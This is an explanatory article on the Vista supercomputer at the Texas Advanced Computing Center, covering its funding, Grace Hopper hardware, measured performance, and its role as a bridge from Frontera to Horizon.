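# Vista: the Texas Advanced Computing Center's Grace Hopper supercomputer and its use through the NAIRR pilot

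## What Vista is, who paid for it and how it came about

Vista is a supercomputer at the University of Texas at Austin. The university's Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) runs it for scientists and engineers across the United States. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency, funded it. TACC's web page *Vista* describes it as a bridge between two larger systems, Frontera and Horizon. Vista went into full production in September 2024 and was still in service in December 2026, as shown by a notice in TACC's *User Updates* of maintenance on the first of that month.

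### Nodes, GPUs and node-hours

A supercomputer is a large group of computers, called nodes, that can work on one problem together. Each node has its own processors and memory, and a fast network carries data between nodes. Vista has 856 nodes. Researchers log in over the internet and submit a job, which is a program plus a request for a certain number of nodes for a certain number of hours. A scheduling program starts the job when enough nodes are free.

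Every node has at least one central processing unit (CPU), a general-purpose processor that works through varied instructions on a limited number of cores. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. Chip makers developed GPUs to draw video game graphics, but GPUs also suit AI training, which consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. Many scientific simulations can use GPUs too, once their programs have been rewritten. Vista has one GPU in each of 600 nodes. The other 256 nodes have none and run programs that have not yet been rewritten for GPUs.

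The speed of such a machine depends on the number format it uses. FP64 stores each number in 64 binary digits, which gives about sixteen significant decimal digits. Weather and airflow simulations usually need this precision because they repeat calculations over many steps, and small rounding errors can grow. FP16 uses 16 binary digits and keeps only about three decimal digits. That is enough for much of the work in training an AI model, and the shorter numbers take a quarter of the memory and let the chip do far more operations each second.

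Computer makers quote speed as peak performance, the most operations per second the hardware could do in theory. This figure is calculated rather than measured. Each Vista node without a GPU has 144 cores, and each core can finish 16 FP64 operations per tick of a clock that ticks 3.1 billion times a second. Multiplying these numbers gives about 7.1 trillion operations per second, or 7.1 teraflops, the figure TACC lists. Real programs run below the peak, often far below, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other nodes.

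TACC allocates time on Vista in node-hours. One node-hour is the use of one node for one hour, so a job that runs on eight nodes for six hours uses 48 node-hours. To calculate a job's charge, TACC multiplies its node-hours by a rate for the type of node.

Universities share machines like this because few research groups could buy one, and even fewer could keep it busy. AI research in medicine or biology often needs hundreds of GPUs working in parallel, according to UT Austin News' *UT Doubles Size of One of World's Most Powerful AI Computing Hubs*, but a single group seldom needs them all year. Rising prices have strengthened the case for sharing. In his August 2026 talk *Horizon*, TACC's director, Dan Stanzione, said that a typical server with two GPUs cost $20,000 in 2021 and now costs about $150,000, plus another $500,000 for the cooling equipment it needs. A shared machine can also stay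 in nearly full use, as Frontera, TACC's main system from 2019, did with more than 95% of its nodes in use at any time.

Sharing depends on users giving the hardware back. Stanzione described one laboratory that wanted to keep its own AI model loaded for about 18 months, which would have stopped anyone else from using a million dollars' worth of equipment. Vista's scheduler prevents this in the ordinary queues by limiting each job to 48 hours.

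### From announcement to production

TACC announced Vista in November 2023, at the time of the SC23 supercomputing conference in Denver. In its press release, *Vista*, the centre said it expected the machine to arrive in early 2024. TACC already had one new system with Intel processors and another with AMD processors. Vista would be its first with Arm main processors, a design best known from mobile phones, and so would let staff and users try a third option before TACC chose the hardware for Horizon. Katie Antypas, who directed NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, said in the same release that Vista would serve the broad research and education community and support "responsible and trustworthy AI research".

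Two months later, on 25 January 2024, the university announced what looked like a different project, a Center for Generative AI built around a new cluster of 600 NVIDIA GPUs. Levy (2024) reported for the university, in *New Texas Center Will Create Generative AI Computing Cluster*, that TACC would host and support the cluster, called Vista. The Center is part of the university's Machine Learning Laboratory and is led jointly by the engineering school and the College of Natural Sciences. It first focused on biosciences, health care, computer vision and natural language processing. Its director at the time, Alex Dimakis, argued that open models, open data and peer-reviewed research were the safest way to develop AI, and that universities were the right place for them.

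The researchers also had a more practical reason. Sujay Sanghavi, a member of the Center's scientific board, told the student newspaper of the problems he and his colleagues wanted to solve, "we don't have the computer to actually make it happen". His colleague Atlas Wang said the Center could give GPU access only to a small group of people, and that he planned to make a cheaper, cut-down version of the model for wider use. The Daily Texan reported both remarks in *New generative AI center launches as one of biggest for universities* (2024), before the Center's expected opening that April.

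TACC installed Vista in the summer of 2024 and gave a first group of users access before declaring it in full production on 4 September. In full production, any researcher with a grant of computing time can run jobs, and TACC undertakes to keep the system working. In TACC's announcement, *Vista*, Adam Klivans of the Center's scientific board said that his team had trained very large neural networks during the early period, much faster than TACC's other advanced systems could. He called the cluster a "game-changer for the AI community at UT Austin". TACC also addressed the announcement to the national "open science community", which would get time on Vista through the Frontera project and a new federal programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot.

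### The NSF supplement and the $12 million estimate

According to TACC's *Vista User Guide* (2026), NSF paid for Vista through a supplement to award 1818253, the grant that funded Frontera. A supplement adds money to an existing grant, so Vista has no award or published budget of its own.

What remains is the public record of the Frontera award, in which NSF lists the sums it committed year by year:

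| US fiscal year | Amount committed |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $60,000,000 |
| 2019 | $2,999,135 |
| 2020 | $4,000,000 |
| 2023 | $11,999,999 |

Only the last of these fits Vista. Fiscal 2023 ended on 30 September 2023, some weeks before TACC announced the machine, and NSF lists nothing later. In the closing report he filed on the award in July 2025, Stanzione wrote that the project had most recently served to "stand up the bridge system" to Horizon. He did not name Vista there or give its cost, but no other machine matches the description.

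The usual figure for Vista's cost, $12 million, is an inference from this record. It comes from *TACC Fires Up “Vista” Bridge To Future “Horizon” Supercomputer*, an article in The Next Platform, a trade publication on high-end computing. The article said that, going by the funding document for Frontera and TACC's various upgrades since 2018, it "looks like" Vista cost $12 million, and that the publication was still trying to confirm the sum. The 2023 money was very likely the Vista supplement, but the figure assumes that the supplement covered the whole price, which is true only if nobody else contributed.

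A rough calculation gives some reason to doubt it. For 856 nodes, $12 million is about $14,000 a node, including the network and storage. Frontera's $60 million bought 8,008 nodes, nearly all without GPUs, at about $7,500 each, and Stanzione says a node in a big cluster has normally cost $6,000 to $8,000 over twenty years. At $12 million, Vista's nodes would have cost less than twice as much as Frontera's, although seven in ten of them have a GPU that was in great demand at the time. TACC may have got a very good price, or it may have had more than $12 million to spend.

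### Two programmes, one machine

The university is the obvious candidate for a second contributor. When it launched the Center, its president, Jay Hartzell, spoke of "our significant investment in the Center for Generative AI", and the 600 GPUs were the Center's main asset at the time. Levy mentions NSF only as the backer of a separate AI institute on campus. TACC's two press releases name NSF as Vista's funder and don't mention university money. Depending on which side's announcements they saw, readers would take Vista for either a national facility or the private cluster of a campus research centre.

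Hartzell's phrase is weak evidence, since an investment in a research centre can pay for staff or electricity. The change in the share of nodes with GPUs is more suggestive. In November 2023 TACC expected it to be "a little more than half", but in the finished machine it is 70%. University money for the Center would explain the increase, but so would a change of mind at TACC or a smaller order of nodes without GPUs.

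The Center for Generative AI also allocates some of the time on Vista. Its *Call for Proposals for Vista GPU Resources* invited applications from September 2024, to be judged by the Center's own scientific board. The Center capped the size of standard awards but did not give the total it had to distribute, so its share of the machine's time is unknown.

Later statements from the university make the overlap harder to sort out. In 2025 UT Austin News reported that the Center was doubling its capacity to more than 1,000 GPUs, with $20 million from the Texas Legislature towards the new ones, and that the Center's computing was reserved for the university's own faculty and students. Doubling to that number implies that the Center already had about 500 GPUs. Apart from Vista's, the only GPUs it is known to have added by then were the 72 in a newer system that Davidson (2025) described in *UT Austin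 Becomes an AI Research Powerhouse with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The figures are consistent only if the university was counting most of Vista's 600 GPUs as the Center's, but TACC offers those same GPUs to researchers nationwide.

NSF, TACC and the university do not appear to have said publicly how they divided the cost or the computing time. The evidence weakly suggests that the university paid for some of the hardware, but does not show how much. NSF probably contributed $12 million, and the full price of Vista appears to be unpublished.

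### Who built it

The suppliers are much better documented, and they did not change between the first announcement and the last. Gigabyte manufactured the nodes, and Dell Technologies integrated them with the racks and cables into one system. VAST Data supplied the storage, which holds files on flash memory instead of spinning disks. The storage is linked to Stampede3, the Intel-based machine that TACC was bringing into service at about the same time. TACC had already tried out a smaller VAST system on its Stampede line.

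NVIDIA supplied the GPUs, the Arm-based CPUs and the network between the nodes, which together largely determine how fast Vista computes. Frontera's main processors came from Intel and its network from Mellanox, which NVIDIA has since bought. TACC installed Vista in its existing data centre on the university's campus, whereas Horizon needed a new hall in Round Rock, outside Austin.

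## The hardware and what its performance figures mean

### The GH node

Each of Vista's 600 GPU nodes, which TACC calls GH nodes, is built around an NVIDIA GH200 superchip, a module that holds one Grace CPU and one Hopper GPU. Grace has 72 Arm cores and 120 GB of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory similar to that in laptops. Hopper, NVIDIA's 2022 generation of GPU, has 96 GB of HBM3 memory, which it can read at up to 4,000 GB/s, about eight times as fast as Grace can read its own memory.

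In a typical job, the Grace cores load the data from storage, prepare it and send it to the GPU, which does most of the arithmetic. An ordinary server sends that data over a PCIe bus, the general-purpose connection that also serves network cards and disks. A Gen5 PCIe bus carries 64 GB/s in each direction. The GH200 instead uses a direct link called NVLink-C2C. NVIDIA's datasheet for the superchip lists the link's speed as 900 GB/s, which is the total for both directions. Each direction carries 450 GB/s, about seven times the PCIe figure. At best, filling the GPU's 96 GB of memory takes 0.2 seconds over NVLink-C2C and 1.5 seconds over PCIe.

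The link also changes how a program can use memory. On a PCIe system, the CPU and GPU have separate memories, and programmers usually have to copy data from one to the other before using it. On the GH200, each processor can read and write the other's memory directly, and the hardware keeps the data consistent between them. A program that needs more than the GPU's 96 GB can keep the rest in Grace's memory. At two bytes per parameter, an AI model of at most 48 billion parameters would fit in the GPU's memory, and one of at most 108 billion would fit in the two memories together, with no room left for anything else.

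How fast this works depends on which processor reads which memory. Li, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture*, measured all four combinations:

| | Grace's memory (GB/s) | Hopper's memory (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Grace CPU | 418–446 | 142–146 |
| Hopper GPU | 465–475 | 3,365–3,680 |

The GPU can access Grace's memory about as fast as Grace can, but that memory is still seven or eight times slower than the GPU's own. Programmers therefore need to think about which memory holds their data.

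The same researchers, who work at TACC, tested how data movement affects speed, using a tool that intercepts a CPU program's large matrix multiplications and runs them on the GPU. They tried it on PARSEC, which calculates how electrons behave in materials. PARSEC took 415 seconds on a Vista node without a GPU. On a GH node, it took 426 seconds when the tool copied the matrices to the GPU and back for each multiplication, with more than half of that time spent copying. With NVIDIA's automatic system for moving data, it took 470 seconds. When the tool moved each matrix once and left it in the GPU's memory, the run took 220 seconds, including 1.3 seconds spent moving data.

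Shared memory saves programmers work. Wichitrnithed, Valseth and colleagues (2025), in *GPU-acceleration of the Discontinuous Galerkin Shallow Water Equations Model (DG-SWEM) with OpenACC*, adapted a hurricane storm-surge model to Vista's GPUs. They needed to add only 147 lines to the 48,674-line program, partly because they did not have to write separate instructions for copying each array.

### The GG node

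The other 256 nodes, called GG nodes, each have two Grace processors and no GPU. NVLink-C2C joins the two processors, so a program can use all 144 cores and 240 GB of memory as one computer. TACC gives the memory bandwidth as 850 GiB/s (about 910 GB/s).

The GG nodes suit programs that have not been adapted for GPUs but can be recompiled for Arm. They also suit work that GPUs do badly, such as treating each piece of data differently or running many small, unrelated tasks. Simulations that spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory benefit from the nodes' high memory speed. TACC estimates that the low-power memory and energy-efficient processor design can together save over 200 watts per node. A GG node-hour uses a third as much of a project's allocation as a GH node-hour, so running a program on a GH node saves allocation only if it runs more than three times as fast there.

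### Network and storage

Vista's nodes exchange data over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Each GH node has a 400 gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) connection, and each GG node has a 200 Gb/s connection. A byte is eight bits, so these connections carry 50 and 25 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction. A published paper on Vista by Wichitrnithed and colleagues mistakenly gives both speeds in gigabytes, which makes them eight times too high.

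The switches form a two-level "fat tree". Each rack has its own lower-level switch, which connects 32 GH nodes or 64 GG nodes, and sixteen core switches connect the racks. Each rack switch has two 400 Gb/s cables to each core switch, 32 in total, which can carry as much data out of the rack as its nodes can send. In principle, all the nodes can therefore send data to other racks at full speed at the same time, and a job loses little performance if the scheduler spreads it across different racks.

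The more important limit for AI work is that each node has only one GPU, so any job with two or more GPUs has to use the network. Servers for training large models often hold eight GPUs, which NVIDIA connects with NVLink at 900 GB/s per GPU, or 450 GB/s each way. A GPU on Vista can send data to another at only a ninth of that one-way speed.

How much the slower connection between GPUs delays a job depends on how the job divides its work. Suppose eight GPUs each train a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on different data. After every step they have to average their corrections to the parameters, which take up 2 GB at two bytes each. With the usual method each GPU sends 3.5 GB, which takes at least 0.07 seconds on Vista and 0.008 seconds in an eight-GPU server. If the calculation for each step takes a second, the difference is small, and the program can avoid some of the delay by sending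 the first corrections while it calculates the others. But if a model is too large for one GPU and the programmer splits every layer across several, the GPUs have to exchange results at each layer, and these exchanges can take up much of the running time on the slower connection.

Vista's disadvantage is smaller in jobs that would need several eight-GPU servers anyway. NVIDIA's Eos system has eight H100 GPUs in each node and one 400 Gb/s connection per GPU, according to *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025), so its GPUs have the same bandwidth between nodes as Vista's. The German supercomputer JUPITER has half that bandwidth. Each of its nodes has four directly linked GH200s, with 200 Gb/s per superchip to the rest of the machine, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026).

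Wichitrnithed and colleagues used the storm-surge model to simulate Hurricane Harvey on a mesh of 6.7 million triangles. One GH node was about four times as fast as one GG node, but eight GH nodes were only 2.55 times as fast as eight GG nodes. The GPUs finished their calculations quickly, so communication took up a growing share of the time as nodes were added. The network was probably not the only cause, because data also passed through Grace's memory on its way between GPUs. Wichitrnithed and colleagues attribute this detour to a limitation in the communication software.

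Vista's flash storage especially helps AI training, because training programs often read many small files in random order, and a spinning disk must move its read head for each one. Users get a small, backed-up home directory and a large "scratch" area with no quota. TACC may delete any scratch file that nobody has used for ten days. Each user can also keep up to 1 TB on a separate file system shared with TACC's other machines.

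### How to calculate the peak figures

NVIDIA rates the GPU in the GH200 at 34 teraflops in FP64, or 20.4 petaflops for 600 GPUs. The GPU also contains tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices. These reach 67 teraflops in FP64, or 40.2 petaflops for the whole machine, but only matrix multiplications can use them.

The choice between these two figures can reverse a comparison. The Next Platform wrote that Vista's GPUs had 5.3% more peak performance than all of Frontera, which has a peak of 38.75 petaflops. That comparison uses a peak of 40.8 petaflops for Vista's GPUs, which counts the tensor cores. NVIDIA's figure of 67 teraflops per GPU gives a lead of 3.7%. For programs that can't use the tensor cores, Vista's GPUs have about half of Frontera's peak.

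The GG node's peak of 7.1 teraflops is based on each core performing 16 operations per clock cycle. Each core has four arithmetic units that handle two 64-bit numbers at a time, and a multiplication and addition done in one step count as two operations, so 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. TACC's specification page lists a clock speed of 3.1 GHz, which matches this peak, and NVIDIA also gives 7.1 teraflops for the two-processor chip. TACC's user guide lists 3.4 GHz, which would raise the peak to 7.8 teraflops. The lower figure is better because peak performance is calculated with all cores busy, and they may reach 3.4 GHz only when the chip is lightly loaded.

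Vista has 80,064 Grace cores across its GH and GG nodes. Their combined peak is 4.0 petaflops at 3.1 GHz, or 4.1 petaflops if the GG nodes run at 3.4 GHz. The Grace processors add about a fifth to the GPUs' 20.4 petaflops.

TACC's guide lists 1,979 teraflops in FP16 for each GH node, the figure most likely to mislead readers interested in AI. NVIDIA's datasheet marks this number "with sparsity" and gives 990 teraflops without it. Sparsity here means that two of every four numbers in one of the matrices are zero, which lets the GPU skip them. Developers can prepare a finished model this way, but they normally train models with full matrices, for which the 990 figure applies. TACC's specification page correctly gives 1,979 teraflops only for FP8, an even shorter number format. All 600 GPUs together therefore have a peak of about 0.59 exaflops in FP16, not the 1.19 exaflops implied by the guide's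 figure.

Even the correct peaks assume that the processor never waits for data. To reach 34 teraflops with a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, the GPU has to perform 8.5 operations for each byte it fetches, or 68 for each FP64 number. Multiplying large matrices easily meets this condition because the GPU uses each number many times, but many simulations perform far fewer operations per byte. The storm-surge model uses 32-bit numbers, for which the GPU's peak is 67 teraflops. One of its main routines performs 1.8 operations per byte, so memory bandwidth alone limits it to about 7 teraflops. Wichitrnithed and colleagues measured 1.9 teraflops, less than 3% of the peak. The GPU was still four times as fast as two Grace processors.

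### Conflicting specifications

Vista's GPU is almost certainly an H100, although TACC's user guide calls it an H200. The H200 has 141 GB of memory, and Vista's GPUs have 96 GB. TACC's specification page and NVIDIA's datasheet both list the H100. The similar name of the GH200 superchip probably caused the mistake. Both GPUs have the same peak performance, but someone planning to run a large model could overestimate the memory of each GPU by 45 GB.

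The number of GH nodes is usually given as 600, and *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (Stanzione, 2026) still gave that figure in May 2026. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists "608 GH H100s". TACC's guide describes 19 racks of 32 GH nodes, which also makes 608. Perhaps TACC installed 608 and keeps eight as spares or for its own tests. Four racks of 64 GG nodes make 256, but TACC's 2024 announcement gave a total of 860 nodes, which leaves 260 after subtracting 600 GH nodes. The login nodes are also GG nodes and may account for the other four. Fewer nodes are available on a given day, and a sample listing in the guide shows 596 GH nodes and 251 GG nodes.

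Figures for Vista's storage range from 10 to 30 petabytes (PB). In *Characteristic Science Applications*, Ruhela (2025), a manager at TACC, gives Vista 15 PB of a 30 PB pool that it shares with Stampede3. The Next Platform evidently reported the whole pool. TACC's guide gives about 10 PB for the scratch area alone, which could be the part of Vista's share that users can fill.

According to Ruhela's slides, the supplement to Frontera funded half of Vista and "UT-Austin AI initiatives" funded the other half, a split the official announcements did not mention. If NSF's half was the $12 million in its award record, Vista cost about $24 million, or $28,000 per node. That is a much more plausible price for a machine with 600 GPUs than the usual estimate of $12 million.

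### Measured performance

*Performance Analysis of Scientific Applications on an NVIDIA Grace System* (Ruhela, Cazes and colleagues, 2024) reports TACC's first published tests, which ran important research programs on the GG nodes and compared the results with those from TACC's Intel and AMD processors. According to TACC's user guide, GG nodes deliver 1.5 to 2 times the performance of Stampede3's "CLX" nodes, which have Intel processors of the same generation as Frontera's. That agrees fairly well with the peak figures of 7.1 teraflops for a GG node and about 4.6 for a Frontera node.

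Grace has no clear lead over newer Intel processors. *First Impressions of the NVIDIA Grace CPU Superchip* compares the same two-processor chip, on a system other than Vista, with the high-bandwidth memory version of Intel's Sapphire Rapids. Grace was 9% faster in Linpack, the standard supercomputer test, but 17% slower in matrix multiplication. It was 7% faster in the airflow program OpenFOAM and 6% to 18% slower in Gromacs, which simulates molecules.

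Ruhela and colleagues promised a second paper, on the GH nodes, but it does not appear to have come out. The best substitute is the work of Li and colleagues, who tested their tool on MuST, another program for studying materials. They calculated the energy of an alloy of 5,600 atoms on equal numbers of GH and GG nodes. From 25 to 150 nodes, the GH nodes were 2.6 to 3.0 times as fast. GH nodes use only about twice as much power under full load, so they also needed less energy for the same result. MuST is a favourable case because, on the GG nodes, it spent about 90% of its time in matrix routines that suit a GPU. A poor adaptation can still lose much of the speedup, as in a test with 50 nodes where the GPU version by MuST's own developers was only 1.4 times as fast as the GG nodes.

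Having one GPU for 72 cores can also cause problems, as Bohm, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing NAMD Performance on TACC Vista*. NAMD is a program that simulates large molecules, and its developers had designed part of it for an older machine with about eight cores per GPU. On Vista, 72 cores had to take turns using one GPU. The researchers still concluded that NAMD handled large systems "reasonably well" on Vista, where they ran a model of about one billion atoms. They reduced the waiting with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several processes use a GPU at the same time.

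TACC tested MPS with Amber, another molecular simulation program, by running two simulations at once on one GPU. Together they finished 1.2 times as fast as they would have one after the other. Without MPS, running them together was no faster. Since TACC charges for the whole node, a user would be charged about a sixth less. However, the GPU itself did only about 12% more work in the same time. The rest of the gain came from about 12 seconds of preparation on the CPU, which one simulation could do while the other was using the GPU. In a run of several hours, those seconds would hardly matter, and the gain would be close to 12%.

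## Vista as the bridge from Frontera to Horizon

A bridge system is a smaller supercomputer that a centre runs between two large ones, to add capacity as the old machine ages and to prepare for the new one. When TACC announced Vista in 2023, Stanzione said it would add capacity, "particularly for AI", help users begin porting their programs, and give TACC experience with one of three types of hardware it was considering for Horizon.

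Horizon is a much bigger commitment. It is the main machine of NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, whose $457 million budget includes data centre rent and other running costs, according to The Next Platform's *TACC’s “Horizon” Supercomputer Sets The Pace For Academic Science* (2025).

### Capacity while Frontera aged

Frontera had 8,368 nodes without GPUs and 90 nodes with a total of 360 GPUs, according to Stanzione's May 2026 slides. TACC's comparison with similar Intel nodes suggests that each of Vista's 256 GG nodes does the work of 1.5 to 2 Frontera nodes. Together they would match about 380 to 510 Frontera nodes, or roughly 5% of Frontera. Vista's 600 GPUs are newer and more numerous than Frontera's. Vista therefore added a lot of capacity for AI and other GPU work but very little for older simulation programs.

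Researchers had run 697,000 jobs on Vista by 13 May 2026, or about 1,100 a day since it entered production. That is about a tenth of the jobs that users submit to TACC's four largest systems, although a job can range from a short test on one node to a two-day run on many.

The extra capacity became more important in 2025, when TACC could no longer promise researchers a full year on Frontera. The machine was over six years old, and TACC did not know how much money it would have for the coming year. TACC wrote on its *Allocations* page that "we cannot guarantee the availability and reliability of Frontera or its planned successor". It stopped taking applications for two of Frontera's three main types of allocation, beginning with allocations due to start on 1 September 2025, and later did the same for the third and largest type. Projects already on Frontera could ask for short extensions, and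 new projects could still apply for time on Vista or Stampede3.

TACC expected to switch Frontera off around 31 May 2026, after the first users had moved to Horizon. Horizon was late, and Frontera kept running for another four and a half months. TACC accepted the last Frontera jobs on 15 October 2026 and gave users four months to retrieve their files. Horizon opened to early users 33 days after the job cutoff, so for about a month most researchers could use neither machine.

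The gap is longer for programs that cannot use GPUs, because Horizon's CPU-only nodes are not due until early 2027. Until then, these programs can run on Vista's GG nodes or on Stampede3. Horizon's GPU nodes also have CPU cores, but a program that used only those would leave each node's four expensive GPUs idle.

### From Intel to Arm, and from processors to GPUs

Users moving from Frontera to Vista faced two changes. One was the switch from x86 processors, the family made by Intel and AMD, to Arm processors. The two families use different instructions, so a program compiled for one does not run on the other. Users who have the source code can usually recompile it for Arm. Problems arise when a program depends on commercial software available only for x86, or contains routines written by hand for Intel's instructions.

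The move to GPUs generally takes much more work. Programmers have to find calculations that the GPU can do thousands of at a time, rewrite them, and keep the data in the GPU's memory for as long as possible. The effort varies widely. The storm-surge model needed only 147 new lines of code, while the developers of EPW, a program for studying materials, spent three years moving it to GPUs.

EPW is one of the 11 Characteristic Science Applications, research programs that TACC chose to help design and test Horizon. Stanzione calls them "our acceptance tests" in TACC's *Opening The Future of Science*, meaning that TACC uses them to check that Horizon performs as it should. Their developers ran them on Vista first. Five of the development teams spoke at an online event in June 2026, and TACC's account gives Vista results for two of the programs, EPW and the molecular simulation program NAMD.

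#### EPW

EPW calculates how the electrons in a material interact with the vibrations of its atoms, which affects how well the material conducts electricity. Feliciano Giustino, who leads the work, said at the event that his group had made EPW 30 times faster on Vista's GPUs. The comparison is with an old version of the program on a node without a GPU.

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-phonon physics at the exascale*, timed three versions of EPW on Vista and two other supercomputers. Their test calculated how easily electrons move through silicon. On Vista, they ran version 5.9 on all 144 cores of a GG node and version 6.1 on a GH node. Across the three machines, the new version was 19 to 29 times as fast as the old one. In a harder test on narrow ribbons of tin one atom thick, it was about 7 to 30 times as fast.

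Much of the improvement came from changing how the program used CPU cores, not from GPUs. In version 5.9, all the cores worked together on one step at a time, and at each step they had to exchange results and read from files. Adding cores did not shorten the time this took. Version 6.0 divided the cores into groups that worked on different steps independently, which made the program 3.1 to 4.7 times as fast on the same processors. Version 6.1 added the GPU and a better way of sharing work among the CPU cores, for a further speedup of 5.3 to 6.3 times.

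The second gain better shows what a GH node offers over a GG node. A GH node-hour uses three times as much of a project's allocation as a GG node-hour, so EPW users still get about twice as much work from the same allocation, though far less than thirty times as much.

The tests also showed ways in which Vista's nodes suited EPW poorly. EPW normally assigns one process to each GPU, which left Vista's GPU partly idle. Kim and colleagues used NVIDIA's MPS to let four processes share it, which cut the time for the main calculation by about half. Memory was harder to work around, because EPW's main table of data grows quickly with the width of the tin ribbon. From about 14 nanometres, the table no longer fitted in one GH node. For the widest ribbon, 19.4 nanometres, it took up 458 GB, which would fill the GPU memory of five GH nodes.

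In May 2026 the EPW team reached an 80-fold speedup on Horizon test nodes for a different calculation, of how materials absorb light. TACC does not say what baseline this was measured against, and the calculations differ, so the 80-fold speedup and Vista's 30-fold speedup cannot be used to compare the speeds of the two machines' nodes.

#### NAMD

David Hardy, one of NAMD's developers, reported "really good results scaling up to 512 nodes of Vista". Scaling means how much faster a simulation of a fixed size runs on more nodes. To create large enough tests, the researchers repeated a virus model of 1.07 million atoms to make systems of up to about a billion atoms.

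The number of nodes is impressive, at 85% of Vista's GPU nodes and eight times the most that TACC allows an ordinary job to use, but it does not show how efficiently NAMD used them. A program that runs 100 times as fast on 512 nodes as on one has scaled to 512 nodes but wasted most of their capacity. In their technical slides, Bohm, Hardy and colleagues were more cautious than Hardy was at the event. They listed several limits on performance, including the bottleneck caused by 72 cores sharing one GPU.

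These large runs used NAMD's "offload" mode, in which the CPU manages the simulation and sends the heaviest calculations to the GPU. NAMD also has a faster "GPU-resident" mode that runs nearly the whole simulation on the GPU, but extending that mode across several nodes is still a long-term project. Many researchers do not need to spread a simulation across nodes. A team studying glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, already uses the resident mode on Vista and simulates about 90 nanoseconds a day. The team plans to run many separate simulations on Horizon, one on each GPU.

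The two programs are good evidence that Vista helped experienced developers prepare for Horizon, but weaker evidence that it helped ordinary users, who rarely have three years to prepare or direct help from TACC's staff.

### Testing Horizon's design

For Horizon, TACC chose NVIDIA and Arm hardware, as in Vista, over the Intel processors of Stampede3 and the AMD processors of Lonestar6. Horizon's GPU nodes combine Grace processors with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, and its other nodes will have Vera, the Arm processor that follows Grace.

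Vista's influence on the choice is less clear. Stanzione said in August 2026 that Vista had been "instrumental" in porting software, making the final performance projections and "validating the ARM switch". The last phrase could mean that TACC already favoured Arm and used Vista to check for serious problems. TACC had time to change its plans, since Vista had been in production for over a year when details of Horizon's design came out in November 2025. But TACC does not appear to have published a comparison of the three options or its reasons for the decision.

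Vista and Stampede3 also served as a trial of VAST's flash storage before TACC ordered 400 PB of it for Horizon. The trial was fairly small, with about 3,000 computers across the two systems connected to the storage. Horizon will have nearly twice as many compute nodes.

#### The 72 Blackwell GPUs

TACC added a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs because tests on Vista's Hopper GPUs could not show how programs would run on Blackwell. Stanzione said in his August 2026 talk that this had happened six months earlier, or about February. The teams behind the Characteristic Science Applications tested their programs on the rack. Developers at Ohio State University also used it to tune MVAPICH, the software that many programs at TACC use to send data between nodes. TACC's June 2026 list of Vista's ordinary queues has none for Blackwell, so the rack was probably open only to selected testers.

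It is probably the same rack that the university had already installed for its own AI researchers. That system, which Davidson described in January 2025, was also a GB200 NVL72 with 72 GPUs at TACC, and Stanzione refers to "our NVL-72 cabinet" in the singular. TACC probably connected the university's rack to Vista about a year after it arrived, but TACC may have bought a second one.

The rack was a good test of the Blackwell chip but an imperfect model of Horizon. NVLink directly connects all 72 GPUs in an NVL72, but only the four GPUs within each Horizon node. Data moving between Horizon nodes has to use InfiniBand.

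### What changes on a Horizon node

TACC's *Horizon User Guide* gives most of the figures needed to compare the two machines' nodes:

| | Vista GH | Vista GG | Horizon GPU node | Horizon Vera node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1 Hopper | none | 4 Blackwell | none |
| CPU cores | 72 | 144 | 144 | 176 |
| GPU memory | 96 GB | none | about 795 GB | none |
| CPU memory | 120 GB | 240 GB | about 1,030 GB | 768 GB |
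| Peak FP64 (teraflops) | 34 | 7.1 | 160 | over 13 |
| Network (Gb/s) | 400 | 200 | 2 × 800 | 400 |

Stanzione's slides describe 2,000 GPU nodes with two GPUs each, while the more recent guide describes 1,000 nodes with four GPUs each. Both configurations total 4,000 GPUs.

A Horizon GPU node is much more powerful than a GH node mainly because it has four GPUs. Each has about twice as much memory as Vista's GPU, but only 18% more peak performance in FP64 and the same 400 Gb/s share of the network. Horizon's Blackwell GPUs have a lower peak speed in FP64 matrix multiplication than Vista's Hopper GPUs, about 40 teraflops on the tensor cores compared with 67, because NVIDIA devoted more of the newer chip to the short number formats used in AI. Programs can make up the difference with the Ozaki method, which splits each FP64 number into several shorter ones, multiplies those and combines the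 results. TACC estimates that this would give Horizon about 288 petaflops in matrix multiplication.

Most of the porting work on Vista carries over to Horizon. Both machines have Arm processors, NVIDIA GPUs, InfiniBand and VAST storage, so a program that runs on Vista should need little change to start on Horizon. The Vera nodes should be the easier move because they have the same basic layout as Vista's GG nodes, with two Arm processors each. TACC expects a Vera node to be about twice as fast as a GG node.

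Programs written for one GPU per node need more attention. Each Vista node has one GPU, one processor and one network connection. On Horizon, each process has to use the right GPU out of four, along with the processor, memory and network port closest to it. Stanzione reported that network settings alone could make a tenfold difference to performance, and called getting data onto the right path the biggest challenge in early tests. TACC plans to set many of these options automatically.

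Developers who make the change will also benefit from faster connections within a Horizon node, where two GPUs can exchange data at about 300 GB/s in each direction, six times the speed between two GPUs on Vista. A large AI model split across four GPUs would therefore spend much less time waiting for data. The four GPUs in one node could also together hold the 458 GB table for EPW's widest ribbon. NAMD should benefit from having 36 CPU cores per GPU instead of 72, although its developers still list tuning for Horizon as future work.

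### Horizon's delays and current status

In 2023 TACC planned Horizon for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. By the time Vista entered production, the planned date was 2026. TACC later announced on its Horizon web page that production would begin in spring 2026, then changed this to fall.

Some of the reasons were ordinary. Fitting the cooling doors on 28 racks took ten weeks, and TACC had to rent chillers because parts were in short supply. TACC could not have foreseen these problems from its work on Vista, because Vista is in an older building and Horizon's racks each draw about 215 kilowatts.

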